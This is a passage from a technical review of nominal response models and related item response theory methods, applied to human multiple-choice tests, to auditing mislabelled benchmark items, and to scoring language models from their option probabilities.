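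The correct option had the highest slope on all 47 items in both data sets. Each item had between five and nine options, so this would almost never happen by chance. A majority vote would have failed on item 14, where a wrong option was far more popular than the right one. The NRM can still identify the correct option there because the students who chose it also tended to choose the correct options on other items.

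To check that the estimates were stable, Smith and colleagues repeated each fit 10,000 times from random starting values. For each item, at least 90 percent of the runs gave similar slopes, and the rest gave shifted values in the same order. But they could tell that the scale pointed the right way because they knew the key. Without the key, they would have needed an anchor item or some other assumption to set the direction, and popularity might have been a poor guide. On seven items in the PhysPort data, the most common wrong option had the lowest slope or tied for the lowest. If the scale had been reversed, this popular misconception would have had the highest slope or tied for the highest.

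The ranking of the wrong options was much less stable. The table lists the options of three items from highest to lowest slope, with an equals sign between options with about the same slope.

| Item | PhysPort data | LASSO data |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | E, F, B, D, G = C, H, A | E, B, H, A = D, G, C, F |
| 19 | B, A, E, D = F, C, G, H | B, A, D, C, G, H, F, E |
| 34 | E, F = A, D, C, B | E, B, F, A, D, C |

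The correct option ranks first every time. On item 17, F is the highest-ranked wrong option in the PhysPort data and the lowest in the LASSO data. On item 34, the most common wrong option, B, moves from last to second. The most common wrong option ranks higher in the LASSO data on 45 of the 47 items. Partial credit based on these slopes would therefore reward different mistakes depending on which students supplied the data.

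Specifying the key would not have helped. The 2019 analysis used the same PhysPort answers and treated the correct option separately, and its order of wrong options agreed with the one Smith and colleagues obtained without the key. The results depended far more on the choice of students than on the model.

Smith and colleagues had expected differences only among rarely chosen options. When few students choose an option, each has a large influence on its slope. Item 19 fits this explanation, because the two rankings agree once we remove options E and F, which fewer than 1 percent of the PhysPort students chose. Most items don't fit it. On item 34, for example, the most popular wrong option moved, while the less popular options kept nearly the same order.

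They also noticed that LASSO students chose the less common options more often, both before and after instruction. They suggest this might explain why rankings from the pooled data resemble the LASSO rankings, even though PhysPort supplied 56 percent of the pooled answers, but they say they don't have a complete explanation. They propose testing the idea by drawing a PhysPort sample with fewer students who chose the most common wrong option.

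If the NRM described both groups correctly, the slopes would have the same order in each, since shifting or stretching the ability scale can't change that order. With this many students, chance is also unlikely to have moved a popular option from last place to second. The two groups probably differed in something other than ability.

Careless answering is one possibility. Students who answer at random choose the rare options more often than other students do, and they get most items wrong. If the LASSO data contained more of these students, the rare options would have lower slopes there, and a popular misconception held by attentive students would look better by comparison. Smith and colleagues did not test this, and they removed only response sets with more than two blanks.

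The 10,000 repeated fits don't address the problem, because they vary the starting values but not the sample of students. On six items, including item 19, the best wrong option was the same in every analysis, and it was never the most popular one. This is reasonable evidence that, on those items, some students who missed the answer were closer to it than the majority.

### Checking doubtful keys

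Item response models can also help find wrong labels in a benchmark's key, since the rest of the key still gives a rough measure of each AI model's ability. If an item's label is wrong, strong models will tend to choose a different answer, and weaker models will appear to do better on that item.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that a total score adequately summarises a model's ability, and proves that right answers to any two items should then never be negatively correlated across models. Items with low average correlations with the rest of the benchmark are therefore suspect. The researchers applied this test to nine benchmarks, with 40 to 91 language models on each, and had reviewers examine the 50 most suspicious items per benchmark. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals, a psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment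 and a native Thai speaker.

On the benchmark where the method worked best, the reviewers confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 flagged items (84 percent). Some of the flaws were wrong labels, while others were ambiguous questions or errors by the automatic grader. For example, the grader marked $7.00 wrong because the expected answer was $7. In a separate check of 100 items from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, about 30 were invalid, about 28 of them because of grading and about one because of a wrong label.

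*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) fits each item's right-or-wrong answers twice, once on the assumption that an arbitrarily strong model would always give the keyed answer and once on the assumption that it never would. It flags the item if the second version fits better, which happened for 874 of 19,164 items.

This audit relied mainly on a language model, GPT-5.4, to confirm flags after reading strong models' arguments for and against each label. Excluding items it considered a matter of taste, GPT-5.4 judged 95 percent of the 200 most strongly flagged items to be mislabelled. It may share errors with the models whose answers raised the flags, so this is weaker evidence than a review by outside experts. Land and Bikel also reviewed the strongest flags themselves and found that GPT-5.4 caught many real failures but sometimes defended a label on an item with no clear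 best answer.

Ranking items by how often the ten most able models disagreed with the label is much simpler and did nearly as well. By the same standard, 91.5 percent of its top 200 items were mislabelled. Most of the signal therefore comes from disagreement between strong models and the key. The audit's method also needs a reasonably large group of models. Of the 100 items it flagged most strongly, 98 percent were mislabelled when it used all 114 models, 90 percent when it used 29, and 71 percent when it used seven.

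Both audits used only right-or-wrong data. Data on the chosen options would show which answers the strong models choose instead of the keyed one. If the key for the item with options A to D wrongly named B, respondents at θ = −1, 0 and 1 would appear to answer correctly 34, 41 and 35 percent of the time, and the item would look uninformative rather than miskeyed. An NRM fitted to the same choices would give A the highest slope, which would suggest A as a replacement label.

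Option-level data would also help distinguish kinds of fault. Land and Bikel found a mathematics item with two identical correct options, (4, π), which differed only by a space in the underlying code. Binary scoring counts one of them as wrong. If models choose between the two regardless of ability, the NRM gives them equal slopes, and a reviewer who saw this would know to look for duplicates. On an ambiguous item, strong models might split similarly between two different answers.

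These benefits would apply to a minority of the flags in that audit. In 703 of the 874 flagged items, a model had to pick the better of two responses. With only two options, knowing that a model did not pick the keyed response already shows that it picked the other, unless it declared a tie.

The NRM can also suggest a replacement key when none of the options is right, because some option will still have the highest slope. One flagged item asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The keyed answer is 150, and the correct answer, 240, is not among the options.

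The hardest flags to interpret are those on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two independent experts had to reach the keyed answer to each question. The audit flagged six of the 165 items. On these, weak models answered almost at random, while strong models converged on one plausible alternative to the keyed answer. If the experts are right, the strong models share a mistake, and an NRM would give that mistake the highest slope. Land and Bikel accept that response data can't distinguish a shared mistake from a wrong label, so they treat their flags as a list of questions for people to review.

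## Which assumptions fail on multiple-choice tests, and what repairs exist?

An NRM can suggest a replacement label, or rank respondents without a key, only if its curves describe how respondents choose answers. On human tests, these curves have been wrong in several ways. Psychometricians have proposed repairs for most of these problems, but some of the repairs need an answer key.

### Guessing

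For the item with options A to D, the NRM predicts that the weakest respondents will nearly all choose D, whereas random guessers would choose it only a quarter of the time. Samejima (1979), in *A New Family of Models for the Multiple-Choice Item*, objected that Bock's model assumes every examinee seriously compares the options. In her view, it suits only well-supervised tests whose instructions strongly discourage guessing. She also criticised the three-parameter model, in which people either know the answer or guess blindly. Test writers make distractors plausible on purpose, and examinees need some understanding to be attracted by one.

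Her repair adds a hidden category for respondents who neither solve the item nor see the appeal of any distractor. They guess evenly among the m options, which gives

P(k | θ) = [exp(a_k θ + c_k) + (1/m) exp(a_0 θ + c_0)] / Σ_j exp(a_j θ + c_j)

Here a_0 and c_0 are the slope and intercept of the hidden category, and the sum runs over that category and all the options. The hidden category has the lowest slope, so at very low ability nearly everyone belongs to it and each option's probability approaches 1/m. The table adds to the worked item a hidden category whose slope and intercept are both −2.

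| θ | In the hidden category | A, plain NRM | A, with guessing | D, plain NRM | D, with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| −3 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

When respondents guess, the probability of choosing the correct option first falls as ability rises, because respondents who know a little are drawn to the distractors. Samejima found the same dip in her own examples and noted that it resembled a curve from a real mathematics item. If few test takers have abilities below the dip, the curve seems to level off at a floor lower than 1/m, the chance rate for an item with m options. This could explain why researchers often report guessing parameters below that rate.

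Allowing for guessing makes a right answer ambiguous, because it can indicate either a strong respondent or a very weak one. Under the plain NRM, the likelihood of any set of answers has at most one peak, but Samejima shows that this isn't guaranteed when guessing is added to her model for ordered categories.

Thissen and Steinberg's 1984 multiple-choice model replaces the 1/m with a separate proportion for each option, estimated from the data. These proportions can differ because people who guess may prefer the middle positions, for example, and language models also have position preferences.

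Samejima's hidden category could in principle also be used to determine the missing sign, that is, which end of the ability scale is high, without an answer key. Reversing the scale would give this category the highest slope, which her model forbids. But this method works only if the sample includes enough very weak respondents and they guess evenly, much as the entropy rule of Chen and colleagues requires.

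Not all weak respondents guess. Segado and colleagues report that, on tests whose distractors come from research into students' mistakes, even students who scored below chance strongly favoured particular wrong answers. For such students, the plain NRM, which converges on one option, may be closer to the truth than a model that spreads responses evenly across the options.

### Eliminating options first

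Many test-takers rule out the options they recognise as wrong and guess among the rest. The education researcher Leo Nedelsky used this idea in 1954 to set pass marks, and Verstralen and Verhelst later turned it into a statistical model. *The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items* (Bechger, Maris and colleagues, 2003) describes the model's properties.

Each distractor has a difficulty d, and a respondent of ability θ recognises it as wrong with probability exp(θ − d) / [1 + exp(θ − d)], as in the Rasch model. Respondents never rule out the correct option. Suppose an item's three distractors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. A respondent at θ = 0 rules them out with probabilities of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. The chance of ruling out exactly the first two is 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73, or about 0.27, and the respondent then chooses between the correct option and the hardest distractor with equal probability.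 Adding up all eight combinations gives a probability of 0.46 for the correct option and 0.09, 0.17 and 0.28 for the distractors.

As ability falls, the model sensibly approaches equal probabilities for all options, because respondents can't rule any out. It also needs only one parameter per distractor. But it implies that the correct option is more likely than any distractor at every ability, so an evaluator with enough respondents could recover the key by taking the most common answer to each item. This fails on item 14 of the physics test, where 59 percent of the answers were the same wrong option.

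Bechger and colleagues also compare three ways of recording an answer. In their example, recording the chosen option gives slightly more information than recording only whether the answer was right. It gives no more when there are only two options or all distractors are equally hard. Knowing exactly which options the respondent had ruled out would give much more. An evaluator could try to collect this by asking respondents to mark every option they consider wrong, instead of choosing a single answer.

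### Solving first, choosing later

The NRM assumes that a respondent compares all the options of an item at once. If we raise the intercept of B in the worked item by 1, making B more attractive to everyone, the probability of A at θ = 0 falls from 0.27 to 0.16. That drop makes little sense for someone who works out the answer before looking at the options.

Suh and Bolt (2010), in *Nested Logit Models for Multiple-Choice Item Response Data*, designed a model for items where solving comes first. It has one formula for the correct option, r, and another for each wrong option, k:

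P(r | θ) = exp(aθ + c) / [1 + exp(aθ + c)]

P(k | θ) = [1 − P(r | θ)] × exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ_w exp(a_w θ + c_w)

The first line is the ordinary two-parameter model. The second uses an NRM to divide the probability of a wrong answer among the wrong options, with a sum over those options only. Making B more attractive now reduces the probabilities of C and D but leaves A unchanged. A version with guessing replaces the first line with the three-parameter model.

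The probabilities of the wrong options add up to 1 − P(r | θ), so an analyst can use which wrong option respondents chose on some items and ignore it on others without changing the form of the curve for the correct answer. The NRM lacks this property. In the worked item, the log-odds of A against all the wrong options together rise by 1.20 between θ = −1 and θ = 0 but by 1.05 between θ = 0 and θ = 1, whereas a two-parameter model requires equal rises.

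The nested model needs an answer key, because the analyst has to specify which option belongs in the first line. Without a key, the analyst could try each option there and keep the version that fits best, but if strong respondents share a mistake, that version could treat the wrong option as correct.

*Same Test, Better Scores* (Storme, Myszkowski and colleagues, 2019) compared these models on the answers of 2,949 French job applicants to an online reasoning test. Each of its 20 items was an incomplete series of patterns with six answer options. The table gives the reliability of the ability estimates, which is the share of their variation that isn't measurement error.

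| Model | Uses the chosen wrong option | Allows for guessing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | No | No | 0.849 |
| NRM | Yes | No | 0.857 |
| Nested logit, two-parameter | Yes | No | 0.867 |
| Three-parameter | No | Yes | 0.868 |
| Nested logit, three-parameter | Yes | Yes | 0.887 |

The three-parameter model was more reliable than the NRM, even though it doesn't use information about which wrong option was chosen. Allowing for guessing therefore mattered more here than recording the chosen option. Doing both raised the reliability from 0.868 to 0.887, about as much as adding four items to the test would. Most of the gain was at low ability.

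These reliabilities are calculated from the fitted models, so if a model's information estimate is too high, its reliability will be too. Storme and colleagues had no measure of job performance to check the scores against. They also caution that a better fit doesn't prove the applicants solved each question before comparing the options, since people may go back and forth between the two. Many benchmark questions can't be solved before looking at the options, because the task is to pick which of the listed statements is true.

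### Rare options and small samples

The repairs mostly add parameters, and a benchmark with 100 four-option items already needs 600 of them under the plain NRM.

| Model | Parameters per four-option item | For 100 items | Needs an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nedelsky | 3 | 300 | Yes |
| NRM | 6 | 600 | No, except for the sign |
| Nested logit, two-parameter | 6 | 600 | Yes |
| Nested logit, three-parameter | 7 | 700 | Yes |
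| Samejima's model with guessing | 8 | 800 | No |
| Thissen and Steinberg's model | 11 | 1,100 | No |

Under the guideline of ten respondents per parameter, the NRM in this table would need 6,000 respondents. Storme and colleagues had about 15 applicants per parameter for their two-parameter nested model and were still unsure whether that was enough. Bechger and colleagues cite simulations of a model very similar to Nedelsky's and conclude that estimating a separate slope for every distractor is infeasible without a huge sample.

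How precisely we can estimate the slopes of wrong options depends more on how many respondents chose each one than on the total number of answers. Suppose 100 language models answer an item, 80 get it right, and the 20 errors are split evenly between B and C. If the abilities of those 20 models had a standard deviation of 1, the estimated difference between the slopes of B and C would have a standard error of about 0.45, even if we knew every model's ability exactly. The true difference in the worked item is 0.6, so the estimates would put the two options in the wrong order about 9 percent of the time. If 100 respondents chose B and another 100 chose C, the standard error would be 0.14.

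*An analysis of (dis)ordered categories, thresholds, and crossings* (García-Pérez, 2017) gives an example of such a reversal in simulated data. Of 500 respondents, six chose the first category of one item and three chose the second. The true slopes for these categories were −2.45 and −1.18, but the fitted NRM gave −1.99 and −2.08.

Estimates of ability are less affected, because errors in the slopes of different items partly cancel. When Liu and colleagues simulated 20-item tests from the NRM, the average error in ability was 0.237 with 1,000 respondents, 0.228 with 2,000 and 0.231 with 4,000. Adding respondents beyond 1,000 therefore barely improved the estimates, at least when the NRM was the true model. They did not test samples smaller than 1,000, and nearly all AI evaluations have fewer respondents than that. A sample large enough to rank respondents may still be too small to rank the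 wrong options, and those rankings can be unstable even with thousands of respondents.

### Steps in the wrong order

Rare categories can also put the partial credit model's step parameters out of order. For example, an item with levels 0, 1 and 2 might have steps b_1 = 1 and b_2 = −1. At θ = 0, the exponents are 0, −1 and 0, so the probabilities are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. Level 1 never has a higher probability than this 0.16, so it is not the most likely level at any ability.

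Many applied researchers treat such disorder as a fault in the item. *Adjusting for cross-cultural differences in computer-adaptive tests of quality of life* requires every category to be the most likely answer somewhere on the scale, and rescores items that violate this, for example by changing levels 0-1-2-3-4 to 0-1-2-3-3. *Assessment of Cataract Surgery Outcome Using the Modified Catquest Short-Form Instrument* says disorder arises when people can't tell the categories apart, rarely use some of them, or find their definitions unclear. It recommends merging categories until the steps are in order.

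Others, including Quan and Wang in *Collapsing or Not?*, hold that the steps needn't increase. In the example above, if ability follows a standard normal curve, a respondent's most probable ability is −0.56 at level 0, 0 at level 1 and 0.56 at level 2, so the levels are still in the right order.

Whether the thresholds are disordered can also depend on the model. In another item that García-Pérez simulated, the five categories received 11, 5, 88, 149 and 247 answers. The table shows three models' results for these same answers.

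| Model | Estimates, from the lowest category upwards | In order? |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized partial credit (steps) | −1.82, −4.61, −1.25, 0.23 | No |
| Graded response (thresholds) | −2.33, −2.12, −0.81, 0.16 | Yes |
| NRM (slopes) | −2.80, −1.53, −0.56, 1.35, 3.54 | Yes |

The graded response model forces its thresholds to be in order, so their order is no evidence of whether the second category was in its proper place. The NRM does not constrain the order of its slopes, and they increased, as the true slopes did. This suggests that the category was in its proper place and merely rare.

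The evidence favours this second view. Disordered steps show that few respondents end up at a level compared with its neighbours, and an unclear definition is only one possible reason. It is sensible to inspect the item and, if there are enough answers, check its NRM slopes. Studies differ in whether they check the order of categories. *State of the psychometric methods* discusses one analysis that found disordered thresholds in 9 of 51 questionnaire items, most often involving the answer "rarely", and two others that did not examine category order.

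### Merging categories

Merging is the usual remedy for both rare and disordered categories, but Quan and Wang prove that if answers follow the generalized partial credit model, the merged answers no longer do. For example, merging levels 1 and 2 of the earlier item with steps −0.5 and 1.0 leaves a right-or-wrong item. The model requires the log-odds of the merged level to rise linearly with θ, but they rise by 1.08 between θ = −2 and θ = −1 and by 1.62 between θ = 1 and θ = 2.

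The graded response model doesn't have this problem, because merging two neighbouring levels just removes the threshold between them.

Quan and Wang then simulated data from both models and merged categories. For partial credit data, merging significantly biased the estimated item parameters, yet the measures of fit could improve. An analyst would take the better fit as confirmation, even though the model had become wrong. The fit measures mislead partly because likelihoods from merged and original data aren't comparable, since it is easier to predict which of three levels an answer falls into than which of four.

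Analysts have no reliable rule for when merging categories is safe. According to Quan and Wang, Harel tried three rules for partial credit data and found that none gave consistent decisions. Harel and Steele later showed that the fit also depends on whether the analyst merges the middle category with the one above or the one below.

Under the NRM, an analyst can safely merge options that have equal slopes. Rarely chosen options are the most tempting to merge, but the analyst knows least about their slopes, so it is hard to check whether they are equal.

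### More than one ability

All these repairs still place respondents on a single scale. Wrong answers may instead reflect separate misconceptions, which two equally knowledgeable respondents needn't share. The multidimensional NRM gives each option a slope on every dimension. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* credits the extension to Takane and de Leeuw. With two dimensions, it replaces a_k θ + c_k by

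a_k1 θ_1 + a_k2 θ_2 + c_k

Suppose θ_1 is knowledge and θ_2 describes which of two misconceptions a respondent leans towards. We keep the worked item's slopes for θ_1. For θ_2, we give B a slope of 0.8, C a slope of −0.8, and A and D slopes of zero. Two respondents with average knowledge but opposite misconceptions then choose as follows.

| Respondent | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
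| θ_1 = 0, θ_2 = 1 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| θ_1 = 0, θ_2 = −1 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

If we scored a long test of such items with the knowledge slopes alone, the respondents' estimated abilities would be about 0.16 and −0.45. The respondent with fewer right answers would rank higher only because B earns more credit than C.

*Application of a Multidimensional Nested Logit Model to Multiple-Choice Test Items* (Bolt, Wollack and Suh, 2012) presents a model in which the choice among wrong options can depend on a different ability from the one behind correct answers. The more closely the two abilities are related, the more the choice of wrong option can contribute to the score. Researchers at a university testing centre could use the model to decide whether to count that choice in scoring.

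Each additional dimension adds three slopes to a four-option item, so 100 items need about 900 parameters with two dimensions and about 4,500 with the 14 dimensions that Segado and colleagues found in their physics data. Revuelta and Ximénez (2017), in *Bayesian Dimensionality Assessment for the Multidimensional Nominal Response Model*, warn that small or moderate samples may barely determine some of the parameters, so they use Bayesian estimation. Sample size requirements are much lower when all levels of an item share their slopes. Jiang, Wang and Weiss (2016), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimation of Item Parameters*, found that 500 respondents were usually enough for a multidimensional graded response model, and 1,000 for tests with 240 items.

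An evaluator with an answer key can tie one dimension to correct answers, as Bolt and colleagues do, and then check whether the wrong options measure the same thing. Without a key, the dimension that explains most of the answers might instead separate models that choose B from models that choose C.

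## What did a nominal response model find in language models?

Psychometricians developed the NRM and later fixes to it for human test-takers. Fei and colleagues adapted it to language models in August 2026, and they believe they were the first to apply it to them. The plain NRM was better at predicting which options language models would choose than models that treat answers only as right or wrong. But its ranking of the language models agreed less with human ratings than a ranking by number of right answers did. A version with three additions did better on both measures.

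### Probabilities instead of choices

A student marks only one option, but a language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next, so an evaluator can see how close each wrong option came to being the answer. Fei and colleagues presented each question with an instruction to answer, recorded the probability of each option letter as the first token of the reply, and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one. The response to a four-option item might therefore be 0.52, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.03 instead of just "A".

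The study covered 189 language models and 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks on school science, medicine, reading, logic and common sense. Each item has two to ten answer options. The models have between 70 million and 235 billion parameters and were released between February 2019 and May 2026. The prompts included no worked examples, and the models could not write out any reasoning before answering.

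Some language models cannot take such a test because their companies' interfaces do not provide the probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, reports that OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but that none were available for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. When an interface listed only the top 20 tokens, Fei and colleagues gave any unlisted option a probability of zero.

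A reasoning model's first token also usually begins its reasoning, not its answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that first-token probabilities therefore don't measure the probability of the answer such a model eventually gives. The abilities in this study describe immediate answers and don't reflect how much better a language model may do after working through a problem.

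### Sharpness, position and fallback

The plain NRM absorbs differences in sharpness and position preference into θ, so Fei and colleagues add a term for each. They also allow for the possibility that language models fall back on a fixed pattern of answers when items are too hard for them.

The first two additions change the line a_k θ + c_k. For one language model and one item, the attractiveness of option k becomes

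u_k = s(a_k θ + c_k + δ_k)

Here s is the language model's sharpness, which is always positive. A value above 1 concentrates the probabilities and a value below 1 spreads them out, without changing the order of the options. δ_k is the language model's preference for the position where option k appears, and it is the same on every item.

The third addition is a weight G between 0 and 1, which grows as the item gets harder for the language model:

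G = 1 / (1 + exp[κ(θ − b) − w])

The item's difficulty is b, and the constants κ and w are the same for all items and language models. The final probabilities combine the attractiveness of each option with a fallback pattern ρ_k, which is again specific to the language model:

P(k) = exp[(1 − G)u_k + Gρ_k] / Σ_j exp[(1 − G)u_j + Gρ_j]

When s = 1 and G, every δ_k and every ρ_k are zero, the formula reduces to the plain NRM. G isn't the probability of guessing, because the formula combines the two patterns before taking exponentials.

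The table applies each addition to the earlier item with options A to D. The values of s, δ, ρ, κ and w are invented for illustration.

| Language model | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1, plain NRM | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| θ = 1, sharp (s = 2) | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| θ = 1, flat (s = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| θ = 1, prefers the second position (δ = 0.6 for B, −0.2 for the others) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
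| θ = −1, plain NRM | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| θ = −1, falls back on the first position (G = 0.47; ρ = 1.5 for A, −0.5 for the others) | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The position preference makes a fairly able language model choose a wrong option. In the last row, the fallback pattern makes a weak model choose the right option only because it comes first.

The NRM has no single difficulty parameter, so Fei and colleagues use an estimate, b, of the ability at which the correct option is as likely as all the wrong ones together. They extend the log-odds of a correct answer in a straight line from θ = 0 to the ability where they reach zero. At θ = 0 in the worked item, the log-odds are −0.99 and rise by 1.12 per unit of ability, so b is 0.99 / 1.12, or 0.88. The exact value is 0.93.

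To fit everything at once, they minimise

−Σ p log P + ½ Σ θ²

The first sum runs over all language models, items and options, and compares each observed probability p with the predicted probability P. The second sum comes from a standard normal prior on ability. Halving every θ while doubling the slopes and κ leaves the predictions unchanged and always reduces the second sum, so the prior doesn't fix the unit of the scale. This rescaling doesn't change the order of the language models, but the size of a gap between two abilities can't be interpreted without a further convention that sets the unit.

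Fitting the item bank means estimating about 304,000 slopes and intercepts. Under the guideline of ten sets of answers per parameter, that would require about three million respondents. The guideline is probably too strict here, because a full set of probabilities contains more information than a single choice. But with only 189 respondents, many of the slopes must still be imprecise.

### Predicting hidden answers

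Fei and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses at a time and predicted them from the rest. They measured how often each statistical model correctly predicted whether an answer was right, and how often it correctly predicted which option the language model ranked first. The binary models don't distinguish between wrong options, so the researchers split the probability of a wrong answer among those options in proportion to how often each occurred in the visible responses to that item.

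They also compared the estimated abilities with ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers to open-ended requests. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the abilities and the ratings for the 48 language models in both data sets. The four-parameter model adds an upper limit on the chance of success to the three-parameter model, so even the strongest respondent may miss an easy item.

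| Method | Right or wrong predicted correctly | Option predicted correctly | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | – | – | 0.866 |
| Two-parameter | 81.6% | 63.7% | 0.857 |
| Three-parameter | 82.3% | 64.2% | 0.874 |
| Four-parameter | 82.3% | 64.3% | 0.885 |
| Plain NRM, fitted to probabilities | 81.6% | 65.7% | 0.766 |
| Plain NRM, fitted to first choices | 81.5% | 67.0% | 0.831 |
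| Adapted NRM | 84.0% | 70.7% | 0.920 |

The adapted NRM came first in every column. The results suggest that its three additions largely overlap, although Fei and colleagues describe them as complementary. Removing any one of them lowered the accuracy of option predictions by at most 0.3 percentage points, whereas removing all three lowered it by 5. The overlap makes sense because δ and ρ can both describe a preference for the first position.

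Hiding single responses is a mild test because, for each hidden response, the fit used both the same language model's answers to thousands of other items and other language models' answers to the same item. This test doesn't show how well the method would work for a new kind of language model.

### Why better prediction came with worse ranking

The plain NRM predicts options well because it lets the mix of wrong answers change with ability, while the binary models used a fixed mix for each item. Its estimate of θ can also help prediction by measuring something other than knowledge, such as confidence. A language model that was confident on most items will probably be confident on the next one, so a θ that partly measures confidence helps predict the model's probabilities, but it is a poor way to rank models by knowledge.

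The worked item shows how large this effect can be. When the response is a set of probabilities, each option's slope is weighted by its probability. Suppose two language models, both with ability 1, take a long test made up of copies of the item. One has a sharpness of 2 and the other 0.5, but both always rank the options in the same order, with the correct one first. The average slope is 0.72 for the sharp model and 0.31 for the flat one. The plain NRM can fit these averages only by varying ability, so it estimates an ability of about 1.8 for the sharp model and 0.4 for the flat one.

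If this is the main problem, using only each language model's first choice should improve the ranking, because the first choice doesn't depend on sharpness. Doing so raised the correlation with Arena from 0.766 to 0.831. Raw accuracy still had a higher correlation, 0.866, and the remaining gap may come from position preferences and guessing. Among the binary models, allowing for guessing raised the correlation from 0.857 to 0.874. Storme and colleagues saw a similar pattern in job applicants, where allowing for guessing mattered more than recording the chosen option.

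Fei and colleagues didn't report Arena correlations for versions with only one or two of the additions, so their results don't show how much each addition contributed to the ranking. The correlations they did report have standard errors between 0.015 and 0.037. Because all the methods used the same 48 language models, the differences between methods are more certain than those errors suggest, but the researchers give no interval for any difference. The adapted NRM's 0.154 advantage over the plain NRM fitted to probabilities is convincing, while the first-choice version's 0.035 shortfall against raw accuracy could be chance.

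Arena ratings are also an imperfect standard for this comparison because they reflect which answers people like in open conversation. People can like talking to a language model that answers medical questions poorly.

### The same habits in other data

Two studies from November 2026 found related effects in public leaderboard records. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* presents a method called Fractional-Response IRT, which places language models with hidden probabilities on the same scale as the others. It uses the two-parameter model for both kinds of record. A right-or-wrong answer enters as 1 or 0, and a set of probabilities enters as q, the probability of the correct option. The fit minimises

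−Σ [q log μ + (1 − q) log(1 − μ)]

where μ is the model's predicted chance of a right answer. The method keeps no information about the wrong options.

The researchers applied the nominal response model to MMLU records for 6,544 language models, 22 of which had both right-or-wrong records and option probabilities. For those 22, the right-or-wrong records tended to give higher ability estimates than the probabilities did. When the researchers replaced each set of probabilities with its most likely option, accuracy came much closer to the right-or-wrong records. A language model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every item gets every item right but has an average q of 0.6. So whether confidence counts as part of ability depends on how the evaluator records the answers.

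Simulations in the same paper suggest that evaluators should be careful when mixing the two formats. Adding 50 respondents with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong answers improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding 100 more right-or-wrong respondents. But adding right-or-wrong respondents to 100 with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives every observation equal weight and the new ones were noisier. The simulations also assume that both formats measure the same thing, and the leaderboard data suggest they may not.

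*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* is about language models' preferences for particular answers. LSIRM, the latent space item response model, places language models and items as points on a map. The log-odds of a right answer equal the language model's overall performance plus the item's easiness minus the distance between their points. The researchers fitted LSIRM to records of whether 1,348 language models answered each of 5,761 items correctly. The items came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

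Items with the same correct answer often ended up close together on the map. In one task about who is telling the truth, the correct answer is "Yes" for 122 items and "No" for 128. A language model called BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, as if it always answered "Yes". Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Neither seems to have distinguished the two kinds of item, which their accuracies of 49 and 51 percent don't show.

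The researchers then estimated how much each language model gained or lost from such tendencies. One language model had 3,253 right answers and ranked 396th on a score that included this estimated effect, but 814th without it. Another had 3,239 right answers and ranked 344th with the effect and 97th without it. Language models with similar total scores can therefore differ greatly in how they reached them.

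The corrected ranks are not necessarily better. In a separate experiment with 17 language models, the correlation between ranks based on option letters and ranks based on the wording of the options fell from 0.980 to 0.882 after the researchers removed the estimated effect of the letters. If items with different correct answers also differ in content, an effect linked to the correct answer can include real differences in knowledge, and a correction may remove these too. The same could happen with the position terms in the adapted NRM. The adapted model's high correlation with Arena suggests that its three additions together helped in that data set, but they might not help in others.

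LSIRM also tests the assumption of a single ability. In a group of 100 language models, the researchers first let each model's performance vary with each combination of task and correct answer. Adding LSIRM's two-dimensional map still improved predictions of held-out responses. The MMLU study found that one dimension accounted for 64 percent of the variation between items in high-school psychology but only 26 percent in abstract algebra. Fei and colleagues use one θ for all 14 benchmarks, which they list as a limitation.

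### Information in the errors

Fei and colleagues calculate that, for the average item, knowing which option a language model chose gives 101 percent more Fisher information than knowing only whether it was right. The worked item comes close to that gain only at low ability. The gain was positive for all 14 benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because the formula can't give a negative result. The 101 percent figure comes from the fitted slopes, so noise in them can inflate it. García-Pérez's objection about guessing also applies. The calculation uses only the nominal part of the adapted NRM and leaves out the fallback pattern. It also assumes that a respondent picks one option, but these models gave a probability for each.

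The prediction results can't show whether the gain is real. The plain NRM predicted right and wrong answers no better than the two-parameter model did. But each language model had about 25,000 visible responses, enough to estimate its ability so precisely that even twice the information would barely improve the predictions.

Fei and colleagues also count informative distractors, wrong options that are the most likely response at some level of ability. Newer benchmarks tend to have more of them, and many recent ones average more than one per item. This result follows partly from the NRM itself, because the option with the lowest slope counts as an informative distractor whenever it is wrong and the range of abilities is wide enough. Items with more options also have more chances to contain one.

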